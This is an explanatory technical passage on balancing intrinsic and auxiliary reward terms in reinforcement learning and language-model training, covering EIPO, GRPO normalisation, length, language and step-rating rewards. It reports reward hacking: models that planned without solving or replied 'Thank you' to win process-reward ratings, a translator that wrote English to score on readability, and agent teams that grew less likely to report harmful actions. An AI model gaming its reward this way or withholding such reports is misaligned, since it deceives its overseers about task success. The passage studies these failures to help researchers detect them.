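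The soccer search takes a lot of computation because all 32 agents train at once, and each processes 2 billion frames before the search can first replace it. More recent methods avoid a large population. Bahrpeyma describes Reward Training Wheels, a 2025 method in which a teacher program adjusts the weights of added terms as a robot's abilities develop. Its developers used it for navigation and for driving a physical vehicle off-road. Like the soccer search, it selects weights by results, without proof that the added terms leave the best policy unchanged.

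### A constraint on extrinsic return

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* sets the acceptable loss of extrinsic return at zero, whereas selecting for a high score leaves it unspecified. The paper's method, extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation (EIPO), looks for the policy with the highest mixed return among those that match the best possible extrinsic return. That best return is unknown, so EIPO approximates it with the return of a second policy trained on the extrinsic reward alone.

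The mixed policy learns from the reward

(1 + α) × r_E + r_I

where r_I already includes a base weight λ₀. The actual weight is then λ = λ₀/(1 + α), so raising α makes the bonus matter less. After each round, the program updates α:

new α = old α − step size × (extrinsic return of the mixed policy − extrinsic return of the extrinsic-only policy)

Suppose α is 1, the step size is 0.01, the mixed policy earns 80 extrinsic points and the extrinsic-only policy earns 100. Then α rises by 0.2 to 1.2, and with λ₀ = 1 the bonus's weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.45. If the mixed policy had earned more than the extrinsic-only policy, α would have fallen and the bonus's weight would have risen. In Devlin and Kudenko's coordination game, where the best joint policy changes at a weight of two thirds, α would have to exceed 0.5 to make coordination best again.

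Training both policies separately would need twice as much experience. EIPO instead lets one policy act while the other learns from the same data, and swaps their roles when progress stops. This works only if the two policies behave similarly, so EIPO limits how much the learning policy can gain by departing from the acting one.

The study compared methods on 61 Atari games by the probability that one would score higher than another, with at least five runs per game. The random-network bonus with a fixed weight had a 0.49 probability of beating training on the game score alone, so over the whole set it was no better than no bonus. EIPO had a 0.65 probability of beating training on the score alone (95% interval 0.62 to 0.67) and a 0.59 probability of beating a bonus that faded out on a fixed schedule.

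In the games where the bonus helps most, EIPO scored about the same on average as a fixed-weight bonus with normalised game scores, though the intervals for both were very wide. EIPO's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from games where a fixed bonus hurts performance. In the games used for the sweep, EIPO also did better than the fixed bonus at every weight tried, which suggests that changing the weight during training helps.

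The changes in α support this explanation. In a small navigation task with distracting objects, α fell until the agent found the goal and later rose as the agent learned to collect the reward. It also rose over time in most Atari games. In Carnival, however, α fell late in training while the score jumped. A schedule that only fades the bonus out would not have made this change.

EIPO replaces one setting with two others, the starting value of α and the step size. The same values worked across all 61 games with the random-network bonus, but gains were less consistent with a curiosity bonus. The researchers expected that the method could become a standard part of reinforcement learning. In 2026, *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* reported that researchers still typically fix the weight and tune it by hand.

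### Separate policies for exploring and performing

EIPO still produces a policy trained partly on the bonus. Schäfer and colleagues remove the bonus from the final policy's reward. An exploring policy learns from the mixed reward and collects experience. A performing policy learns from that experience using only the extrinsic reward, and the designer keeps the performing policy. The weight on the bonus then affects the performing policy's training data but not its objective.

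This arrangement prevents the intrinsic reward from changing the performing policy's optimum, but it can still distract the exploring policy. If the exploring policy spends its time in front of a noisy television, the performing policy gets very little experience of anything else.

Learning from another policy's experience is also less reliable. One version of the method corrects for the difference between the policies by weighting each action by the performing policy's probability of taking it, divided by the exploring policy's. If the performing policy would take an action 60% of the time and the exploring policy takes it 20% of the time, the action counts three times. If the exploring policy takes it only 0.1% of the time, one lucky attempt counts 600 times and can disrupt everything learned so far. Schäfer and colleagues saw returns drop when these ratios became unstable.

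The results below use the visit-count bonus at a weight of 1 and the same basic learning algorithm throughout. The corridor's two numbers are the distance to the goal and the number of empty squares beyond it. In the grid, only an unbroken run of moves to the right leads to the reward. Each figure is an average over all of training, so it reflects both learning speed and final performance.

| Task | No bonus | Bonus, one policy | Bonus, separate policies |
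|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 20 and 20 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Corridor, 30 and 0 | 0.28 | −0.33 | 0.55 |
| Corridor, 30 and 30 | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0.22 |
| Grid, 20 by 20 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.42 |

In the two longest corridors, the bonus displaced the goal when a single policy had to both explore and perform. Using separate policies for the two tasks more than made up the loss in one corridor and recovered about half of it in the other. In the grid, where exploring and scoring require the same behaviour, separation only slowed learning. The results also depend on the bonus and the algorithm. With a curiosity bonus, a single policy averaged 1.16 in the corridor with no squares beyond the goal, while separate policies averaged 0.52.

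The method's clearest benefit was that it tolerated badly chosen weights. In a smaller grid, two of its three versions came close to the best return at almost every weight from 0.01 to 100. In some of the harder tasks, performing policies also reached high returns after up to 40% fewer episodes than the best single-policy methods. However, the designer has to train a second policy.

Keeping the two policies similar makes learning steadier, and Schäfer and colleagues got good results by penalising differences between them. But it can also stop the exploring policy from exploring. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* tested an adapted version with such a penalty on Atari. In the games where the bonus is most useful, the adapted version averaged 1.5 and the plain bonus averaged 385, on a scale that compares scores with those of ordinary training. A few games with huge ratios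 probably account for most of the 385, but the penalty evidently removed most of the bonus's benefit.

In Sheng and Paleja's 2026 method, the influence and variety terms shape only the practice partners. The agent meant to work with people learns alongside these partners from the environment's reward and the steering term, so it has no direct incentive to seek influence or act unusually. It can still learn habits that work only with partners that behave in these ways.

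### Learning the intrinsic term by gradient

A designer can also let a program learn the intrinsic term. Bahrpeyma traces this approach to a 2010 method by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, which adjusted a reward's parameters during the agent's lifetime. In 2018, Zheng and colleagues derived a version for agents that learn by policy gradient, changing their policy in small steps toward a higher return.

A policy with one adjustable number θ shows how this works. Let g_E be the rate at which extrinsic return rises with θ, and g_I the same for intrinsic return. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update on the mixed reward gives

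new θ = θ + 0.1 × (g_E + λg_I)

Raising λ slightly therefore moves the new θ by 0.1 × g_I per unit of λ. The effect on extrinsic return is this amount times g_E′, the value of g_E after the update:

change in extrinsic return per unit of λ = 0.1 × g_E′ × g_I

If the two rates have the same sign, the bonus pushes the policy in a direction that also helps the task, so the program raises λ. If g_E′ is 2 and g_I is −3, the result is −0.6 and the program lowers λ. The same calculation works when a neural network with thousands of parameters replaces λ and produces the whole term.

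This rule accounts only for the effect of the next update. A bonus that leads an agent away from a small nearby reward towards a larger, distant one looks harmful at first, so the program will reduce it. Accounting for later effects requires differentiating through many updates, which takes much more computation.

In 2020, Hu and colleagues used reward terms that a designer had written by hand and learned a separate weight for each term in each situation. In an August 2026 review, Bahrpeyma reports that their programs could exploit helpful terms, ignore harmful ones and make good use of some unhelpful ones. In a 2024 method by Ma and colleagues, a second learning agent produces the added reward and improves it according to the first agent's results. Bahrpeyma rates the computing demands of such methods as high and finds no general guarantee that the learned term preserves the best policy.

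### When the extrinsic reward is rare or noisy

All of these methods rely on measuring extrinsic return, so they work worst where a bonus is most needed. If no agent has ever earned an extrinsic reward, every weight in a sweep ties at zero, and an outer search can't rank the agents. In EIPO, both policies earn nothing, so α doesn't change. The gradient rule's update is zero because it is multiplied by g_E′, which is zero. A separate performing policy has no extrinsic reward to learn from. Until the first success, the agent has to rely on the bonus and weight the designer initially chose.

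Soccer avoids part of this problem because most matches with a goal have a winner, even when the players are poor. Andre and Teller's ranked score, described earlier, also distinguishes among teams that never win, without letting partial credit outweigh a victory.

Noise between training runs causes a different error, making the chosen weight look better than it is. Suppose nine weights are equally good, and the designer trains one agent at each. The best of the nine results will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. Sheng and Paleja's teams without an influence term had a standard deviation of 16.8 points in Pipeline, so the winning weight would seem to add about 25 points. With five runs per weight, the false gain would still be about 11 points. To get an unbiased estimate, the designer has to train new agents at the chosen weight and exclude the runs used to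 choose it.

Liu and colleagues handled noisy match results by changing ratings very slowly. A win against an equal opponent raised a rating by only 0.05 points, and an agent could be replaced only after falling about 21 points behind another, which took hundreds of results. This protects good agents from bad luck but makes the search slow to drop a harmful weight. Bahrpeyma raises the same concern about noise for learned terms, because differences between random seeds can look like the effect of changing the reward.

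A precise measure can also be misleading, and a search that uses it to select weights will favour those that score well because of the flaw. Elo ratings, for example, compare players only with others in the same group. The soccer players with separate discount factors had the highest rating in a tournament among Liu and colleagues' own agents, but did worse than a simpler version against a fixed set of outside opponents.

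### Checks that detect displacement

The easiest check is to record each term separately throughout training, before and after weighting. With these records, researchers can spot an unchecked score, identify the term behind it, and see whether any term has outgrown its original estimate, as the influence term would if its raw size rose tenfold.

Training programs often normalise (rescale) rewards as they run, which can shift the balance between the terms even if the designer doesn't change the weights. If a program divides the game score by 100 and leaves the bonus alone, the effective λ becomes 100 times larger. If it keeps dividing a fading novelty bonus by its recent average size, the bonus stops fading. Bahrpeyma warns of this shift and suggests tracking each term separately.

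The second check is to score the agent with the added terms removed. Every 1,000 episodes, Schäfer and colleagues had the agent play eight episodes using the actions it rated highest and measured its return on the task. Such tests also leave out the random moves an agent makes to explore.

Removing only the newest terms from the score may not be enough. In Sheng and Paleja's experiment with human players, the score was the environment's reward, without the influence, variety or steering terms. In the two-player Pipeline kitchen, people scored 251 points with the new agent and 217 with an agent trained only for variety among its partners. If the score includes the usual cooking bonuses, the 34-point difference equals either one complete soup or two soups cooked and picked up but not served, plus two more onions. A count of deliveries would distinguish the two cases.

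To detect displacement, the designer also has to train comparison agents. Bahrpeyma recommends comparing any method that adapts its added reward with three alternatives: no added reward, the best fixed added reward, and the same method with its adaptation switched off. All of them should get a similar amount of tuning, since a carefully tuned method will often beat a poorly tuned one just because of the tuning. Bahrpeyma also suggests adding a deliberately misleading reward term to see whether the method learns to ignore it.

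A designer who lacks the compute for full comparison runs can continue training two copies of a trained agent, one with a reward term removed and one with it kept. If extrinsic return rises more in the copy without the term, the term was limiting extrinsic return. If return falls after the term is removed, the result is harder to interpret, because an agent may still depend on a term whose weight is too high, as the PIES agents probably did in Montezuma's Revenge.

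## Added reward terms in training language models

Displacement is easier to detect when the extrinsic reward is exact, as it is for a maths problem with a known answer. Many language models now learn from such problems. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and a program gives it 1 point if the answer is correct. Developers often want something besides correctness, or want to guide the model with more than one point per answer, so they add terms:

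| Added term | What earns the reward | Why developers add it |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places | A program can find the answer |
| Length | Staying under a limit | Short answers are cheaper and faster |
| Language consistency | Reasoning in a single language | People can read the reasoning |
| Step scores | Steps that a second model rates as sound | The model gets feedback on each step |
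| Confidence | Being sure of each next word | Nobody has to supply correct answers |

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an early version that was rewarded only for correctness and format, weighted equally. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American math competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

### A weight that cancels

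DeepSeek trained its models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that many other projects now use. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in DeepSeek's case. The program adds up the rewards for each answer and turns the total into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes an answer's tokens (words and pieces of words) more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The change is larger when the advantage is further from zero.

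Suppose a group has four correct answers, and one also earns a style bonus with weight λ. The rewards are 1 + λ, 1, 1 and 1, with a mean of 1 + λ/4. The answer with the bonus is 0.75λ above the mean, and the standard deviation is about 0.433λ. Dividing the first by the second gives an advantage of about 1.73. λ cancels, so the advantage is the same whether the designer sets λ to 0.01 or to 1.

The model learns only style from this question, because without the bonus all four advantages would be zero. The same happens when all four answers are wrong and one is stylish.

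Implementations add a small constant to the divisor so that the program never divides by zero. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the cancellation for a constant of 0.000001. At λ = 0.01, a constant of this size lowers the advantage by only about 0.02%. To halve it, the designer would have to reduce λ to about 0.000002. (Gwak and Ritter use a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which gives 1.5 instead of 1.73, but λ cancels there too.)

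The weight does matter when a group contains both right and wrong answers. With two of each, and the bonus going to one of the correct answers, the advantages are:

| Answer | λ = 0.01 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with bonus | 1.01 | 1.51 |
| Correct, no bonus | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Wrong (each of two) | −1.00 | −0.90 |

A small weight therefore protects correctness in mixed groups but has no effect in tied ones, and tied groups become more common as the model improves. If the model gets a question right half the time, all 16 answers will be correct in about one group in 65,000. At 99% accuracy, this happens in 85% of groups. The added term therefore gains influence during training even though λ stays fixed.

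A reward term that favors one correct answer over another does not lower accuracy on that question, but the model may carry the preference over to other questions. For example, skipping steps may be harmless on easy problems, but a model that learns to do so may also skip steps on hard problems and make mistakes.

In *APR*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derive the same cancellation for a length penalty but also find that the weight matters in practice. When they trained a small model with GRPO, a penalty of 0.0002 per redundant token led to 4.0% higher accuracy and a 4.4% smaller reduction in length than a penalty of 0.0005. Mixed groups, where the weight still has an effect, probably explain the difference.

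Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small differences in the extrinsic reward. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains models to recommend items and rewards each suggestion by the share of people who named it. An item that one person in 40 named can get the same advantage as one that all 40 named. One run with this reward broke down after about 850 steps, though another trained normally once the researchers also controlled length.

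### Three remedies

One remedy is to skip tied groups. Chang and colleagues switched to DAPO, an algorithm that updates the model only on groups with both right and wrong answers. DAPO took 50 steps to reach the accuracy that GRPO reached in 250. But DAPO differs from GRPO in other ways, and they attribute the speedup to its gentler treatment of overlong answers. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of skipping tied groups.

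Another remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. In the four-answer example, the advantage of the stylish answer then becomes 0.75λ, which is 0.0075 for a weight of 0.01 and 0.75 for a weight of 1. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed this change in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, in a variant they call Dr. GRPO. They were addressing a different problem, which is that the division gives extra influence to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), a small improvement is weighted by 1/√(p(1 − p)) when the model succeeds with probability p, which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.99.

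Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division by the length of each answer. That division spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens, so each token of a long wrong answer is penalized less than each token of a short one. GRPO can therefore teach a model to write longer wrong answers even if the reward has no length term. In tests by Liu, Chen and colleagues, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO. Correctness was the only reward in those tests, so they do not show how Dr. GRPO affects added reward terms.

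Evidence is mixed on whether dropping the division improves results. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that it helped when the reward was detailed but noisy, and made little difference when the reward was rare and exact. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured accuracy gains of 0.003 and 0.018 in two runs with a one-billion-parameter model. Neither gain was larger than the variation between random seeds.

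Dropping the division also doesn't stop the term that varies most within a group from having the most influence on the advantage. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that if two unrelated terms have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.2 and 0.98. The researchers trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability, which varied more. One model trained with GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, it wrote a simple English sentence instead of a Japanese one and scored 0.99 for readability. A language model acting as judge preferred this model's translations to those of the untrained model only 35.6% of the time, and dropping the division raised this only to 42.6%.

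The remaining remedy is to normalise each reward separately. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, compute one advantage for each reward, multiply it by that reward's weight, and add up the results. In the four-answer example, correctness contributes nothing and style contributes 1.73λ, so the weight affects the advantage again. A last step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of questions without changing the balance between the terms. If the program multiplied each reward by its weight before normalising, the weight would cancel in every group, mixed or tied.

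Ichihara and colleagues also normalise each reward separately, but then add the results without weights. This raised the judge's preference to 68.8%. Adding rewards without weights saves the designer from tuning them, but gives a minor style rule as much influence as correctness.

Liu, Dong and colleagues compared the methods on a task in which a model with 1.5 billion parameters learns to call other programs. It could earn between −3 and 3 points for making the right calls and 1 point for the required format. The figures are averages over five runs:

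| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, the model never learned the format. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The difference in reward sizes may also have contributed, since the correctness reward varies over 6 points and the format reward over only 1. When the answers in a group are equally correct, the division enlarges the effect of the format reward, and a model that rarely gets the format right may need this to learn it.

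### Limits on length

The same study gives the clearest measurements of a length term competing with correctness. A 7-billion-parameter model earned 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens. In another version, it earned the length point only if the answer was also correct. The table shows results on AIME problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
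| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length point only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length point only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Accuracy fell below its starting level with the plain length reward. The loss may be larger when measured against a model trained on correctness alone, because such training usually raises accuracy. Accuracy on MATH, an easier set of problems, stayed at about 94%, probably because few of those problems need more than 4,000 tokens.

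In a smaller model, the length score reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness dipped. Reducing the length weight did little to restore the balance between length and correctness. Under GRPO, lowering the larger model's length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by less than half a percentage point. The share rose clearly only at 0.25.

The figures in the table suggest why. Training with GRPO lowered accuracy by 5.2 points and raised the share of answers within the limit by 83.5 points, so the switching weight between the original behaviour and the new one is about 5.2/83.5, or 0.06. All four weights in the experiment were well above that. The estimate is rough because it uses test problems and because GRPO does not maximise a plain sum of rewards.

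Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better than lowering its weight. Short wrong answers get no reward, so training on a group of wrong answers no longer pushes the model toward brevity. The combination of this change and GDPO was the only version whose AIME accuracy ended higher than it started.

A correct answer can still receive a negative advantage for being long. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out that this may be unavoidable when nearly every answer in a group is correct. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, the mean reward for correctness is 0.9375, so each correct answer is 0.0625 above the mean. A correct answer then has a negative advantage if its length penalty exceeds the group's average penalty by more than 0.0625. Dropping the division does not help, because it does not change the sign of the advantage.

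The apparent effect of a length term on accuracy also depends on how many tokens the test allows. Chang and colleagues penalise only the text that a model writes after it has settled on an answer, which is mostly repeated checking. Their 7-billion-parameter model wrote 56.7% fewer tokens, and its accuracy on AIME rose from 37.7% to 44.0%. But they cut answers off at 8,192 tokens. Liu, Dong and colleagues allowed 32,000, and what appears to be the same starting model scored 55.4%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from finishing before the cut-off. A designer whose application allows long answers should compare the models without the cut-off.

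### Language and format

DeepSeek's early model often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For the next version, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward left mathematics performance about the same and made coding performance slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read.

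*DeepSeek-R1* also reports that AIME accuracy fell from 77.9% in the early model to 59.0% in the first version after it. DeepSeek's researchers attribute the drop to the small size of the set of example conversations they used to train that version. Only the separate test, which changes one term at a time, measures the effect of the language reward on its own.

*Think Natively* (2025) reports that removing the language reward from a model meant to reason in many languages raised its accuracy, but the model then answered every question in English. Even the correct English answers are failures if the designer counts the language as part of the task.

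Normalisation can make a language reward stricter than its designer intended. Suppose all four solutions in a GRPO group are correct, and three are entirely in Chinese while the fourth contains 2% English technical terms. The fourth loses only 0.02 points, but after normalisation its advantage is −1.73.

Added terms can also improve the task result. *DeepDive* (2025) trained a model to answer difficult questions by searching the web. Accuracy hardly moved from 8% without a format reward. With one, it rose steadily and stayed about 2 percentage points higher. A penalty for redundant searches cut the number of tool calls by about 14% and also raised accuracy late in training.

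### Scores for each step

A reward based only on the final answer does not identify which step went wrong. A second language model, called a process reward model, can provide this information by rating each step. But its ratings are easier to exploit than a comparison with a known answer, so DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of combining the ratings. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on about 8,000 problems, with eight answers to each. The return was either the sum of the ratings from the current step onwards, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, or the lowest of those ratings. Some runs also included a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems.

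| Reward | Average on five maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5 |
| Correct answers only, all problems | 48.3 |
| Sum of step ratings, with or without some correct answers | about 30 |
| Lowest step rating | 49.3 |
| Lowest step rating, plus correct answers on a tenth of problems | 53.3 |

The runs that used sums collapsed at step 25, and their scores in the table are from step 80. The score for each of the other trained models is from its best saved version, so it doesn't reflect any later decline.

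Summing the step ratings failed because the process reward model gave high ratings to steps that only planned a solution. Suppose each planning step earns 0.5 and a faulty solution step earns −1. Three planning steps followed by the faulty step add up to 0.5, while six planning steps and no solution add up to 3. The language model learned to plan without solving the problem, much as the bicycle-riding agent learned to ride in circles. Rewarding changes in the rating, as a potential-based term does, would also stop the points from accumulating.

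When the reward is the lowest step rating, extra planning steps earn nothing more. But in the same example, the lowest rating is 0.5 for an answer that only plans and −1 for the faulty solution, so the model still earns more by avoiding the problem. This may be why the runs that didn't reward correct answers also eventually failed. In one, at about step 270, the ratings kept rising while correctness fell sharply. The model had begun to write replies such as "Thank you" or nothing at all. The process reward model gave these replies high ratings because it rates each step without information about whether anything follows. Rewarding correct answers on just 800 problems prevented this failure.

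It did not prevent every failure. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the step rewards for another model, training collapsed at step 365. Long, repetitive answers had begun to pass the correctness check four steps earlier, and the model quickly learned to produce more of them. This was a single run, and the correctness check was partly at fault, so the result does not establish a safe weight for step rewards.

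### Rewards for confidence

Some methods train models without using correct answers. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced Intuitor, which replaces the correctness reward in GRPO with self-certainty. Self-certainty is low when the model assigns every possible next token the same probability, and rises as the probability concentrates on a few tokens.

*No Free Lunch* (2025) tested several intrinsic rewards on difficult maths problems. Models that had not yet learned to follow instructions improved early in training and matched or beat models trained on correct answers, but their performance declined with more training. Models that could already follow instructions gained little.

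A simple example may explain why accuracy rises and then falls. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and two others 45% of the time, for an average accuracy of 50%, and that whenever it gets a question wrong, it gives the same wrong answer to that question. It can raise its confidence by always giving its most common answer to a question. If it does this first for the question it usually gets right, average accuracy rises to 63%. When it does the same for the other two, accuracy falls to 33%, although its confidence has kept rising.

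Intuitor uses confidence as the whole reward, which is like giving an added term an unlimited weight. Gwak and Ritter tested confidence as a small added term. They had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write eight answers to each of 30 AIME problems. An answer earned 1 point if it agreed with the most common answer and lost 1 point otherwise. Among the agreeing answers, the more confident ones earned up to 0.05 points extra, and the less confident ones lost up to 0.05.

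Average accuracy over four maths and science benchmarks was 2.03 percentage points higher with the confidence term than without it. A different term, which favours answers whose uncertainty varies overall but changes smoothly, gave a gain of 2.08 points. Training went through the 30 problems only twice, so it was probably too short to reveal the later decline. One of the benchmarks consisted of the same 30 problems used for training.

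The limit of 0.05 ensures that an agreeing answer always scores higher than a disagreeing one. But Gwak and Ritter note that when all eight answers agree, GRPO enlarges the small differences between their rewards to its usual scale. If all eight are wrong, the model learns to prefer the most confident version of the wrong answer.

### Teams of language models

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained language model agents to work on tasks as a team. One agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, who exchange messages and files. All the agents run on the same 120-billion-parameter model. Every token any agent writes gets the same advantage, based on the team's total reward, and no agent earns a bonus for helping or communicating.

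This was enough to raise the team's average score on 16 benchmarks from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 training steps. The share of runs in which agents reviewed each other's work also rose, from 40% to 67%. A time limit on each task gave the agents a reason to divide the work.

However, the shared reward did not cover reporting problems to people outside the team, which the researchers also wanted. In safety tests, the agents almost always refused to take harmful actions, but in two of three scenarios they became less likely to make such reports. Zarov and colleagues suspect that the missing reward caused this, though their experiments do not isolate the cause. They plan to try a reward for reporting, which would be part of the goal because the designers would want these reports even if reporting somewhat reduced task performance.

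Other projects do give agents individual credit. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes one method that adds each agent's Shapley value to the team reward. This value is the average difference the agent makes when it joins the group, taken over every order in which the agents could join. Calculating it exactly for nine agents requires results for 512 possible groups, including the empty one, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical as agents are added. The developers of another model, Kimi K2.5, trained only the agent that directs the others because, according to Zarov and colleagues, credit was ambiguous and training was unstable. The experiments with Avalon-M1 include no individual terms, so they cannot show how large an individual bonus could be before it hurt the team.

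The survey also reports that plain GRPO can be unstable in teams, and that normalising advantages separately for each agent makes training converge. Suppose a team succeeds 80% of the time but calls in a checking agent only for hard problems, which the team solves 40% of the time. The checker's work then looks bad compared with the team's average, even when it is done well. Comparing the checker only with its own past or parallel attempts removes this bias, but it doesn't solve the problem of tied groups. If the team succeeds in every attempt and the checker earns an individual bonus in some of them, the bonus alone determines the checker's advantages, whatever its weight.
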